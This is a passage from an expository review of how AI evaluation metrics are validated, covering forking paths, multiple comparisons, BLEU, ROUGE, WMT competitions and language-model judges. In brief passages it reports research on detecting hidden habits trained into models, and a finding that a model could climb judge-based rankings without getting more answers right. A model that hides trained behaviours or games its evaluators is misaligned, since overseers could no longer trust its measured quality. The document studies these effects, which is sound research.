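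AI developers can collect the same kind of evidence by training pairs of models that differ in only one respect. Some controlled experiments, for example, change only the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The two models in a pair share their size, family and data, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they retrained 80 models with hidden habits using a different method, which gave them a second collection. They kept the base model and the habit the same, and compared changes in scores instead of the scores themselves. The logit lens improved most at revealing the habit in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Together, the changes in all the validation scores explained an additional 25% of the variance in that improvement.

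This is better evidence than the correlation across 19 models, because it can't be caused by anything the two versions of a model have in common. It still doesn't show that restoring a model's abilities makes its habit easier to find. The new training method may have separately restored the abilities and made the habit easier to find, with larger effects on both in some models than in others. All 80 pairs also received the same treatment, so the relationship may not hold for other treatments, just as a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for another.

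## How researchers' choices can produce a good correlation

Even with only six chatbots, one metric and one target, the chatbot team has many correlations to choose from. It could include all six chatbots, leave out F as an outlier, or also leave out A as obsolete. It could then compute Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's correlation.

| Chatbots included | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
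| All six | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Without F | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Without A and F | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The team could defend any of these nine figures to a reviewer. It would probably publish 0.92.

Real studies involve many more choices. Researchers pick one of several variants of a metric and often tune a parameter in it, like the one in Rényi efficiency, a measure of tokenizers. They also pick the target that the metric should predict. Some results in safety evaluation flip between F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases, and specificity, which measures only how often harmless cases are correctly left alone. Researchers also decide which models to test and exclude, how to average scores over prompts, which correlation to report, and what value counts as "high". With five parameter values, two targets, three sets of models and three correlation measures, a team has 90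 correlations to choose from. Researcher freedom means being able to make such choices after seeing the results.

### Forking paths

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed psychologists how much damage this freedom can do. They ran a real experiment with 20 students and reported, truthfully, that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). They got this result by making ordinary choices about the analysis after the data came in. They then simulated experiments with no real effect and counted how often at least one defensible analysis gave a significant result, which should happen 5% of the time. Each choice they left open has a counterpart in validation studies.

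| Choice left open | Counterpart in a validation study | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes, or their average | Two targets, or their average | 9.5% |
| Ten more people per group if the first test fails | More models if the first correlation is not significant | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | Whether and how to adjust for model size | 11.7% |
| Dropping one of three conditions, or none | Dropping a model family, or none | 12.6% |
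| All four | All four | 60.7% |

The simulations compared groups of 20 people, so the exact rates will differ for correlations over models. AI researchers are especially tempted to add data because new models come out every month. When simulated researchers started with ten people per group and tested again after each addition, up to 50 per group, they found a false effect 22% of the time.

A p-value can mislead even when a team runs only one analysis, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. Suppose the chatbot team looks at its scatter plot before deciding what to do with F. If F lies on the trend, the team keeps it as its best model. If F lies far off the trend, the team drops it because it came from a different training recipe. Either way, the team calculates one correlation and sincerely believes its reason for keeping or dropping F. But it would have made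 a different choice with different data, and the usual p-value is valid only if the team would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like.

Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value is a statement about data nobody observed, so anyone who reports one has to accept questions about how they would have analysed those data. They came to regret words like "fishing", because researchers who know they didn't fish conclude that they have no problem. They also describe half-correct reasoning that is easy to fall into with metrics. If one of several variants gives a significant result, choosing it is sensible because it may well be the least noisy, but it is a mistake to then treat its correlation as if there had been no other variants to choose from.

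### The best of twenty useless metrics

Suppose a team has human ratings for ten models and tries 20 metrics that are unrelated to the ratings and to one another. With ten models, a correlation is significant if |r| exceeds 0.63. Each metric has a 95% chance of falling short, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The best of the 20 typically has an |r| of about 0.67. If the team accepts only positive correlations, the chance falls to 40%, but a negative correlation is often easy to explain afterwards.

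Testing more models does not reduce the 64% chance that at least one of 20 useless metrics reaches significance, because the correlation needed for significance also falls. But it does weaken the best metric's correlation, which with 50 models typically has an |r| of about 0.30, a value few people would consider good.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here that means requiring p < 0.0025, which raises the correlation needed with ten models from 0.63 to about 0.84. The correction works only if the team counts every metric it tried, including those it dropped after a quick look.

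Metrics are usually correlated with each other, which lowers the chance that at least one gives a false positive. In their first simulation, Simmons and colleagues tested two outcomes that had a correlation of 0.5, and also tested the average of the two. At least one of the three tests gave a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests and about 10% for two. If every pair among the 20 metrics has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one passes is roughly 40%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the chance is roughly 16%, about the same as for three or four independent metrics.

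Overlap also makes false alarms cluster. On average, one of the 20 useless metrics still passes however strongly they overlap, so when false alarms occur less often, more metrics must pass at once. With correlations of 0.9 between the metrics, about six pass together whenever any do, and a paper could present this as a finding that is "robust across six variants".

A permutation test takes the overlap into account. The team shuffles the human ratings among the models, calculates all 20 correlations, records the largest, and repeats this several thousand times. The largest correlation in the real data has to exceed 95% of those maximums. This shuffle treats the models as independent, so related models require a more careful one.

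Selecting the best metric also overstates its correlation when the metrics do work. Suppose all 20 metrics have a true correlation of 0.5 with the ratings and their errors are independent. Over ten models, the best metric will typically show a correlation of around 0.85. On new models, its correlation will fall back to about 0.5.

This selection also happens across a whole field, when researchers publish the metrics that correlate well and abandon the others. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, report that researchers had proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed beat BLEU. Nobody knows how many others were tried and abandoned, so readers can't apply a Bonferroni correction to the published ones.

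### Tuning on half of the models

A common safeguard is to split the models at random, choose the metric and its parameters on one half, and report the correlation on the other. This is much better than reporting the correlation on the models used for tuning, because it removes the advantage that comes from fitting their noise.

When a metric is tuned on a random half of the models and tested on the other half, the halves resemble each other more than either resembles future models. If 20 models come from four families of five, a given family has only about a 3% chance of falling entirely into one half, so almost every family will have members in both. If the tuned parameter suits a quirk of one family, that family's members in the test half will appear to confirm the choice. The halves also share the same prompts and raters. Each half has only ten models, so even without these problems,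 a test correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. A team that dislikes the result can also split the models again.

*Ties Matter* gives an example of a tuned parameter that did not carry over to new data. BLEURT-20, a translation metric, almost never gives two translations exactly the same score, whereas human raters often do. The study therefore treated two translations as tied if their BLEURT-20 scores differed by less than a threshold, which it tuned for the best agreement with the raters. For English to German, swapping the thresholds tuned on the 2021 and 2022 WMT data changed the accuracy by only about 2%. For Chinese to English, neither year's threshold worked well on the other year's data, probably because the raters had tied 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022. Random halves of either year's data would have had nearly the same share of ties, so tuning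 on one half and testing on the other would not have revealed the problem.

### Choosing a benchmark to agree with

When the target is another benchmark, researchers can also choose which benchmark to use. Perlitz and colleagues studied how much such choices matter, using results up to January 2024 for over 200 models and more than 50 benchmarks (they give "over 40" in their description of the set-up).

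The first choice is the reference benchmark, the established one that a new benchmark is supposed to match. AlpacaEval 2 had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three test chat models. Chatbot Arena had a correlation of 0.87 with MT-Bench and 0.36 with a popular leaderboard of open models. Each figure comes from 20 randomly chosen models, so some of the variation is noise, and the approximate 95% intervals for 0.57 and 0.82 overlap slightly. Even so, a developer who wants to show that a benchmark agrees with an established one, or that it measures something new, can probably find a respectable reference that supports the claim.

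The choice of models had an equally large effect. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were compared, which means the two benchmarks ordered between about 82% and nearly all of the model pairs the same way. For the smallest subsets of models, the standard deviation of a correlation across random draws approached 0.25. Benchmarks also agreed less on models with neighbouring ranks, and they almost never agreed on the top three.

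Researchers also choose how high a correlation must be for two benchmarks to count as agreeing. One earlier study required 0.8 for both rank and score correlations, while another required 0.7 for Kendall's τ. Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson's correlation was about 0.86τ + 0.21, so two benchmarks with a τ of 0.70 would typically have a Pearson correlation of 0.81. They would count as agreeing if the threshold were 0.7 for Kendall's or 0.8 for Pearson's, but not if it were 0.8 for Kendall's.

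Perlitz and colleagues recommend four changes:

- Average models' win rates over all suitable reference benchmarks instead of picking one.
- Use at least ten models, sampled at random from the full range.
- Report agreement separately for wide and narrow ranges of quality.
- Replace the fixed threshold with a comparison to other benchmarks. A benchmark agrees with the reference if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks.

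Researchers in one study measured how much their results varied from one reasonable set-up to another. The standard deviation was 0.31 with arbitrary choices. It fell to 0.23 with either the combined reference or their choice of correlation measure, to 0.20 with their selection of models, and to 0.10 with all three together.

That improves consistency, but a procedure can give the same wrong answer every time. If all the reference benchmarks mainly track model size, their average will too. Perlitz and colleagues warn against assuming that benchmarks measure the same thing when strong models may simply do well on all of them. The new threshold is also lenient. If correlations are normally distributed, about 84% of benchmarks will pass, so passing only rules out unusual disagreement. Ten models is still a very small sample, and one drawn from the full range provides little evidence about close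 rivals.

### When the statistic picks the winner

The results of competitions between metrics should be harder to skew, since the organisers fix the models and the human ratings for all entrants. But the organisers still have to choose a statistic, and that choice can determine which metric wins.

How researchers handle ties can raise a metric's correlation with human ratings. *Ties Matter* gives an example with six translations, which human raters score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets only the order of the last two wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gives different scores to four translations that the raters scored equally. In seven of the years from 2010 to 2020, WMT used a version of Kendall's τ that ignores pairs the raters tied. That version gives the first metric 0.78 and the second a perfect 1. Pairwise accuracy with credit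 for correct ties gives them 0.93 and 0.60.

Such differences have changed how metrics rank. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 to score a translation, gave equal scores to about 70% of translation pairs in the 2022 English–German data. Among 18 metrics, it came first under the τ that WMT used that year, sixth under accuracy with credit for ties, and 15th under the older version of τ, which counts a tie as an error whenever the raters saw a difference. Under that version, breaking ties at random could have raised the score of MaTESe, another metric that produces many ties, from −0.46 to about 0.15.

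The τ used in 2022 is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a source text the same score, and the calculation dropped such texts. When *Ties Matter* rounded the scores of Metric-X, one of the strongest entrants, into a few coarse steps, the translations of many difficult texts became tied. Those texts were dropped, and the correlation rose sharply. Dropping texts can also distort a comparison when nobody is trying to exploit it. MaTESe ranked above Metric-X that year, but its correlation covered 773 texts and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X had the higher correlation, 0.296 to 0.281.

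Giving credit for ties in the accuracy measure creates a new problem, because metrics with finely graded scores almost never produce ties. *Ties Matter* therefore gives each metric its own tie threshold, tuned on the test data, and argues that this is fair because every metric gets its best threshold. But in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) found that the procedure favours metrics with continuous scores, and they recommend against tuning on the test set.

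Their main contribution is a way to test the statistics themselves. They built "sentinel" metrics that lack the information needed to judge a translation. One sees only the source text. Another sees the translation but not the source, so it can judge fluency but not accuracy. They trained both to predict human scores from earlier years. Any sensible statistic should rank them low.

They entered the sentinels in the 2023 WMT competition and calculated output-level Pearson correlations over all translations together, within each translation system, and within each source text. The table shows the ranks for Chinese to English. Metrics that don't differ significantly can share a rank.

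| Metric | All together | Within systems | Within source texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the source | 4 | 3 | 14 (last) |
| Sees only the translation | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| GEMBA-MQM, based on GPT-4 | 7 | 9 | 1 |

A metric that did not use the translations at all predicted human scores better than most metrics that did. Some texts are hard to translate, so every system translates them badly, and a metric can predict low human scores from the difficulty of the text alone. Comparing only translations of the same text removes this advantage, and the metric GEMBA-MQM then moves from the middle of the ranking to joint first.

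This problem concerns output-level correlations. At the system level, the source-only sentinel would give every system the same average if they all translated the same texts. For a system-level claim, a ranking of models by training compute can serve as the sentinel instead.

The sentinel results also show that the standards for choosing a statistic can conflict. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) names three: a statistic should measure something interpretable, distinguish between metrics, and rank them stably. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 statistics on 32 metrics and six datasets. On the dataset it examined most closely, no two statistics ranked the metrics identically, and the way of grouping the outputs made more difference than the choice among Pearson, Spearman and Kendall. Pearson's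 correlation over all outputs together was the most stable and the best at separating metrics, but it also ranked the source-only sentinel fourth. Text difficulty is a strong and stable signal, so a statistic that rewards metrics for tracking it will look reliable.

Soft pairwise accuracy does well on the same two standards, and it avoids that problem for system-level claims. Plain pairwise accuracy is coarse. With 14 systems there are 91 pairs, so only 92 scores are possible, and in the 2022 English–German data 21 metrics received only 11 different scores. Thompson and colleagues found that soft pairwise accuracy gave all 21 a different score and, across six datasets, produced 31% more significant differences between metrics. They interpret plain accuracy as the soft version with noise added by rounding each comparison to a win or a loss. That is plausible, but the true order of the metrics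 is unknown, so nobody can check that the additional differences are correct.

In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) use the sentinels to argue for a new output-level statistic. It takes the difference in score between every pair of translations of each source text, then calculates one Pearson correlation over the differences from all the texts. On the 2024 English–German data, the new statistic ranked the translation-only sentinel 16th of 26 metrics, whereas accuracy with credit for ties ranked it sixth. Choosing a statistic because it ranks the sentinels low is itself a use of researcher freedom, but a separate check strengthens the case. DiIanni and Deutsch entered two further rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics, and on the 2023 English–German data the new statistic placed them first and second, while the older one placed them fifth and eighth. However,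 one extreme score can badly distort the new statistic.

### What helps

The easiest remedy is disclosure. Simmons and colleagues ask authors to list every measure they collected, to report results with excluded observations included and results without any adjustment, and to decide in advance when to stop collecting data. They suggest the word "only", as in "we tested only these four metrics", because an author can't write it falsely by accident. They also ask reviewers to be more tolerant of imperfect results. Otherwise, authors have a strong reason to hide them.

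A team can go further and report every reasonable analysis, as in the table of nine correlations above. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. A reader who sees a range from 0.33 to 0.92 learns far more than one who sees only 0.92. The nine results aren't independent, though, since they all come from the same six chatbots. The team also decides which analyses are reasonable, and it can pad the table with variants that are bound to agree.

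Neither kind of reporting provides new evidence. To get some, a team can set aside whole model families, make every choice using the others, and then calculate the correlation once on the families it set aside. This catches family quirks that a random split misses. It requires many families, and the test families can be used only once, because a team that adjusts the metric after a poor result and tries again is tuning on them.

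Fixing criteria in advance directly addresses forking paths, because the team can no longer adapt its analysis to the data. It also makes failure visible. Without their preset threshold, Han and Kim might have reported "substantial agreement" between their judges and people, and few readers would have objected.

Fixing criteria in advance limits the choices that can produce a good correlation, but it leaves some open. A recent example is *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026), which scored language models on how well they forecast the effects of changes to simulated bank call centres, such as adding evening staff. It tested whether this score (the metric) predicts how well the same models forecast the effects of real organisational changes (the target). Siddiqui and Perera fixed five criteria on 29 October 2026, the day before the main benchmark runs began. Across 12 models and 33 real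 changes, the Spearman correlation was 0.92.

| Criterion | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | at least 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | above 0 | 0.50 |
| Lowest correlation with one source of changes left out | at least 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Lowest correlation with one model left out | at least 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Evidence that the models differ on real changes | p < 0.2 | p = 0.07 |

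The result met all five thresholds, some by a wide margin, so nobody can suspect the researchers of moving them afterwards. But the thresholds were easy to meet, since a correlation of 0.6 with an interval barely above zero would also have counted as agreement.

Siddiqui and Perera settled on their final set of changes when they already had the benchmark results. They started with 38 candidates and worried that models might recognise them and know the outcomes. A first screen kept only ten. They disguised the others more heavily, readmitted 23, and fixed the final 33 on 2 November. On the same day they added a check that excluded, for each model, the changes whose source it had identified, which gave a correlation of 0.83. They disclose all of this. Having the results first probably did little harm, because the benchmark ranking would not have told them which real changes would reproduce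 it. But their advance plan did not cover the final set, and the correlation of 0.92 depends on that set. Leaving out two changes, both at one US bank, lowers the correlation to the 0.73 in the table.

Siddiqui and Perera resampled the real changes but kept the 12 models and their benchmark ranking fixed, so the interval from 0.50 to 0.92 reflects only the choice of changes. For the choice of models, the approximate formula for Spearman's correlation gives an interval from 0.67 to 0.98, but it assumes that the 12 are independent. They are not independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic each supplied three, and Google and Alibaba two each. The criteria included leaving out one model at a time, but not one developer at a time.

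Siddiqui and Perera compared their metric with predictors that take less work. The metric ordered 89% of model pairs correctly, compared with 67% for ranking the models by price and 60% for the LMArena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena). They had planned to include LMArena only if it listed every model. One was missing, so they labelled that comparison as added afterwards. The next step would be a replication on models from other developers, keeping the 33 changes and the criteria as they are now. Outsiders cannot easily run it, because Siddiqui and Perera keep the simulator and the real cases private to stop future models from learning the answers.

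## How metrics for generated text have held up

The WMT competition has tested machine translation metrics on new systems and new human ratings nearly every year since 2007, which is an unusual amount of replication. Summarisation metrics and language-model judges have had fewer such tests. The earliest of these claims, also among the most influential, is a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and human ratings, based on five systems.

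### How BLEU and ROUGE compute a score

BLEU compares a translation with one or more human reference translations. For each n from one to four, it calculates a precision pₙ, the share of the translation's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a reference. BLEU counts each distinct n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference that contains it most often. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", this limit lowers the single-word precision of a translation consisting of "the" seven times from 7/7 to 2/7.

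The score combines the four precisions in a geometric average and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 when the translation's length c is greater than the length r of the closest reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. It lowers the score of a system that raises its precision by translating only the easy words. BLEU scores a whole system by adding up the counts and lengths over the full test set, then calculating the precisions and the penalty from those totals.

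*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives a real example, an 18-token machine translation that ends "which will to Miami, Florida". Of its 18 single words, 15 appear in at least one of four reference translations, as do 10 of its 17 word pairs, 5 of its 16 three-word sequences and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences. The reference closest in length also has 18 tokens, so there is no brevity penalty and the BLEU score is the geometric mean of these four fractions, 0.42.

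ROUGE applies the same idea to summaries. In its simplest form it measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the summary. If a reference contains 60 word pairs and a summary includes 15 of them, the summary's ROUGE-2 recall is 0.25. ROUGE-1 uses single words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Neither BLEU nor ROUGE counts a synonym as a match unless a reference contains it.

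### The first validation of BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed BLEU so that developers could score a translation system after every day's changes. They tested it on five "systems" that translated Chinese news into English: three commercial programs and two human translators, one of whom was a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated translations of 50 sentences on a five-point scale. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

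With five data points, Fisher's 95% intervals run from 0.85 to almost 1 for the first correlation and from 0.51 to almost 1 for the second. The translations also varied widely in quality. The three programs had BLEU scores of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the two human translators had 0.19 and 0.26. About 90% of the variance in BLEU came from the difference between the programs and the humans, so the correlations mainly show that BLEU could distinguish human translators from the software of 2002.

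The two best programs provide a harder test. Their BLEU scores were 0.083 and 0.093, and both groups of raters judged the higher-scoring one slightly better. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from only one close pair.

Papineni and colleagues also made some choices after seeing correlations. They chose a maximum length of four words because it correlated best with the English speakers' ratings, apparently the same ratings that produced the 0.99. Lengths of three and five did about as well, so this choice probably inflated the result very little.

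### Systems that BLEU misranked

BLEU hardly constrains word order. In the 18-token example, Callison-Burch and colleagues cut the translation wherever two neighbouring words don't appear as a pair in any reference. The resulting eight pieces can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders without lowering the score. One such order begins "which will he was, when taken". Real systems don't shuffle their output like this, so the argument shows only that BLEU could fail.

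In a 2005 competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, human judges ranked one of the seven Arabic-to-English entries first, but it came sixth on BLEU. The table gives the squared Pearson correlation (R²) between BLEU and two kinds of human rating.

| Human rating | All seven entries | Without the misranked entry |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) | 0.14 | 0.87 |
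| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.74 |

English speakers had helped produce the misranked entry by choosing among the software's suggested phrases and editing the result. In one sentence, it had "will not attend" where a reference translation had "boycott". Its wording conveys the meaning but earns no credit from BLEU. The other six entries were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same parallel texts, and most had been tuned to raise BLEU. Callison-Burch had written the competition paper describing the misranked entry, but the competition's judges provided the ratings.

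A partly human entry arguably doesn't belong in a test of machine translation, so Callison-Burch and colleagues also compared Systran, a commercial program based on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems translating French into English. They trained the second statistical system on only 1/64 of the data, which lowered its BLEU score to just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran's ratings were far higher than its BLEU score implied. Three systems are too few for a correlation, but one clear counterexample refutes the claim that BLEU can compare any two systems.

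BLEU worked for comparing similar systems but failed across different kinds, the reverse of the invented example with families X, Y and Z. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore recommend using it to track changes to one system, compare systems of the same type and tune parameters. They also suggest revisiting ideas, such as using syntax, that researchers had abandoned because BLEU scores did not improve.

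### What 284 correlations show about BLEU

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) collected correlations between BLEU and human ratings that researchers had published by 2017. Reiter used a fixed search and fixed inclusion rules, as medical reviewers do, and found 34 papers with 284 correlations, each based on at least five systems or texts. Reiter classed correlations of at least 0.85 as high and those from 0.70 up to 0.85 as medium, based on the thresholds that a German health institute applies to surrogate endpoints.

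Most of the correlations between BLEU and human evaluations were medium or high for whole translation systems, but they were poor for single translations. For programs that generate text for purposes other than translation, the correlations were poor for both whole systems and single texts. Only one paper compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task, and all its correlations were low or negative. No paper tested BLEU against the experience of real users.

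The correlation changed a lot from year to year even for the same languages and kind of text, as in the WMT results Reiter lists for news translation between German and English.

| Year | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
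| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Reiter concludes that BLEU's validity depends on details of the systems, texts and rating method, which makes it hard to predict in a new setting. But chance may explain much of the variation. If each contest had about 12 systems and the true Spearman correlation were always 0.5, 95% of the results would fall between −0.14 and 0.85. Sixteen of the 20 figures are in that range. The other four are the −0.43 and three high values for German to English from 2013 onwards. WMT's switch from Spearman to Pearson in 2014 may have contributed to two of the high values.

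Either explanation is a problem for a researcher who wants to rely on BLEU in a new study. If the true correlation varies, the researcher doesn't know which value applies. If it is stable at about 0.5, BLEU is a weak predictor everywhere. Reiter advises using BLEU during development but not as the main evidence that a method works.

### Summarisation metrics on newer systems

Until 2020, much of the evidence for summarisation metrics came from the TAC competitions of 2008 and 2009. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) checked whether that evidence still held for neural systems. They collected 25 recent systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Eleven of the systems were extractive (they copy sentences from the article) and 14 were abstractive (they write their own). The researchers split each article's reference summary into short facts,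 about ten on average, and four crowdworkers marked which of these facts each system's summary contained. Deutsch and colleagues later used this collection, called REALSumm, for their work on close pairs.

The metrics ranked very differently on the new systems. On the TAC data, the best two were MoverScore, which compares texts through a language model's representations of words, and JS-2, which compares how often word pairs occur. On the new extractive systems, both correlated at only about 0.1 with the human scores. By the Williams test, ROUGE-2 was significantly better than every other metric on the abstractive systems and on all 25 systems together. On the extractive systems, no metric was significantly better than the rest.

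A correlation of 0.1 over 11 systems has a 95% confidence interval from −0.53 to 0.66, so it doesn't show that MoverScore is useless for extractive systems. MoverScore's correlation on the extractive systems was 0.74 when Bhandari and colleagues compared summaries of the same article, but 0.05 when they compared whole systems. Range restriction may be one reason for the difference, if the extractive systems were close in average quality. The stronger finding is that a metric's lead on one collection did not carry over to another.

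ROUGE-2's success also depends on the human score it was compared with, which counts facts from the same single reference summary that ROUGE uses. A summary that covers different but equally important facts will do badly on both, which raises the correlation without making either a better measure of what readers want. This may partly explain why ROUGE did well here but scored GPT-3's summaries far below those of systems that human judges liked less.

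Researchers have not agreed on which version of ROUGE is best. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, describe one study of news summaries that found ROUGE-4 best and ROUGE-1 worst, one of scientific summaries that found ROUGE-3 best, and a third that found ROUGE-1 best. Including Bhandari and colleagues' result for ROUGE-2, each n-gram length from one to four was best in at least one study.

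Later metrics check a summary for unsupported statements instead of comparing it with a reference, but they have the same difficulty with new material. Dai and colleagues cite a test in which such metrics had Spearman correlations with human judgements of 0.45 to 0.59 on news and −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text. Most collections of human-rated summaries cover news, so developers in other fields have little evidence for judging these metrics.

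### Annual tests of translation metrics

Bhandari and colleagues wanted summarisation researchers to have something like WMT's metrics competition. Each year, WMT's organisers gather new texts, translations from current systems and new human ratings. Entrants have to predict the ratings before seeing them, so they cannot adjust their parameters to fit the result.

The WMT competition is an especially good test of learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on human ratings. COMET-22, for example, was trained on ratings that WMT collected from 2017 to 2019, so every later competition tests it on systems that were not used in its training. Few other validation claims about AI metrics are ever tested this way.

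*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 metrics and 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems per pair. Large language models used as judges were best at ranking whole systems, measured by soft pairwise accuracy. But for single outputs, the top three metrics were YiSi-1, BERTScore and chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. None of these is trained on human ratings, yet they beat both the language models and the learned metrics that had led in recent years.

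The organisers call this surprising and say it needs more analysis. The 2025 texts were longer and deliberately harder, and the languages included Bhojpuri and Maasai, for which learned metrics probably had few or no ratings to train on. The statistic, pairwise accuracy with a tuned tie threshold, may also have put the language models at a disadvantage, since Perrella and colleagues had found that it favours metrics with continuous scores. This bias can't easily explain why chrF beat COMET-22, because both produce continuous scores.

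WMT (2026) describes the 2026 competition as a continuation of the 2025 task. *In the Blind*, a study of automatically built reference translations, reports that the competition's public data contain 102,060 human-annotated items from 48 systems, compared with 250 translations from five systems in the original BLEU study.

*Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces WMT's 2026 results for eight priority language pairs. The best metric reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.924, and all the evaluators based on language models clearly outperformed chrF, COMET-22 and a newer version of COMET. The paper also promotes its own evaluator, TransRubric, which scored 0.920, but this is weaker evidence because the developers calculated the score when the human ratings were already available. The 2026 results can't resolve the puzzle about single outputs because the organisers replaced the accuracy measure for those outputs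 with a correlation of score differences.

These competitions support two of the four claims a metric's developer might make. Good metrics track human ratings of whole translation systems, and they still do so for systems built after the metrics. BLEU was a reasonable start, but other metrics have outperformed it in tests that their developers did not control. The evidence is weaker for languages with little training data, where Lavie and colleagues report poor correlations. They also found that metrics can give high scores to fluent text unrelated to the source.

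WMT's practice shows why even a well-tested metric can't replace human raters. In 2025, the organisers ranked translation systems with automatic metrics before the human ratings were ready. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that this ranking may favour systems that use such metrics to pick the best of several candidate translations. Such a system can raise its metric scores without an equal gain in quality, so the official ranking used human ratings.

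The organisers also used automatic metrics to help choose which systems' translations went into the 2025 metrics test. Human raters may therefore never see translations from a system that existing metrics badly underrate, like the human-assisted entry of 2005. This makes the competition least likely to reveal the errors that current metrics share.

### Language-model judges and Chatbot Arena

Chat models answer open-ended questions that have no single correct reference, so word overlap is of little use. The benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard instead use a language model to compare answers. These judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval has a length-controlled version that adjusts the results for this. According to Oliva and colleagues, the developers validated this version by its Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena.

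Outside tests have found good but imperfect agreement with Chatbot Arena. Perlitz and colleagues found a τ of 0.82 for AlpacaEval 2, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.90, and Han and Kim's median judge agreed less closely with fresh votes. Both results cover models of widely varying quality, so they are weak evidence about how well these methods rank models of similar quality.

Chatbot Arena is also a questionable standard for some purposes, because its users vote for the answer they prefer, and they may prefer a well-presented answer that is wrong. A judge with the same bias will agree with users even when they choose a wrong answer.

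In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They took 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and had five language models judge which of two answers was better without seeing the correct answer. They used the wins and losses to calculate a strength s for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which model A beats model B with probability sA/(sA + sB). They then compared the ranking by strength with the ranking by accuracy.

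The two rankings had a τ above 0.79 on all five benchmarks. On four of them, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, a judge that was poor at the task itself produced a ranking with 38% of pairs in the wrong order when it marked each answer right or wrong, but only 20% when it compared answers. Adjusting for style and for judges' preference for their own answers changed the rankings little.

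These are good results against an objective target, though a τ of 0.79 over ten models would still have an interval from 0.49 to 0.92. They also show a clear sign of a confounder. In about 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the winner and the judges relied on superficial features. A ranking based on such comparisons still agreed with accuracy at a τ of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for the full data, probably because more capable models also write better-looking answers.

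This helps a judge rank existing models, but it is risky when developers use the ranking to guide training. Remeli and Hardt found that repetitive text in an answer cut the probability that judges preferred it from 0.81 to 0.29. The effect disappeared when one answer was right and the other wrong. A model trained to stop repeating itself could therefore win many of the comparisons where both answers are right or both are wrong, and move up the ranking without answering any more questions correctly.

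## How measures used before and during pretraining have held up

Metrics for generated text require a trained model. With a metric that works earlier, a developer choosing a tokenizer or a training corpus could avoid a full training run for every candidate. The best-documented example is Rényi efficiency, a score for tokenizers introduced in 2023. One of its developers later helped construct cases in which it fails, and other groups have since tested it on new languages, tasks and models.

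### What Rényi efficiency measures

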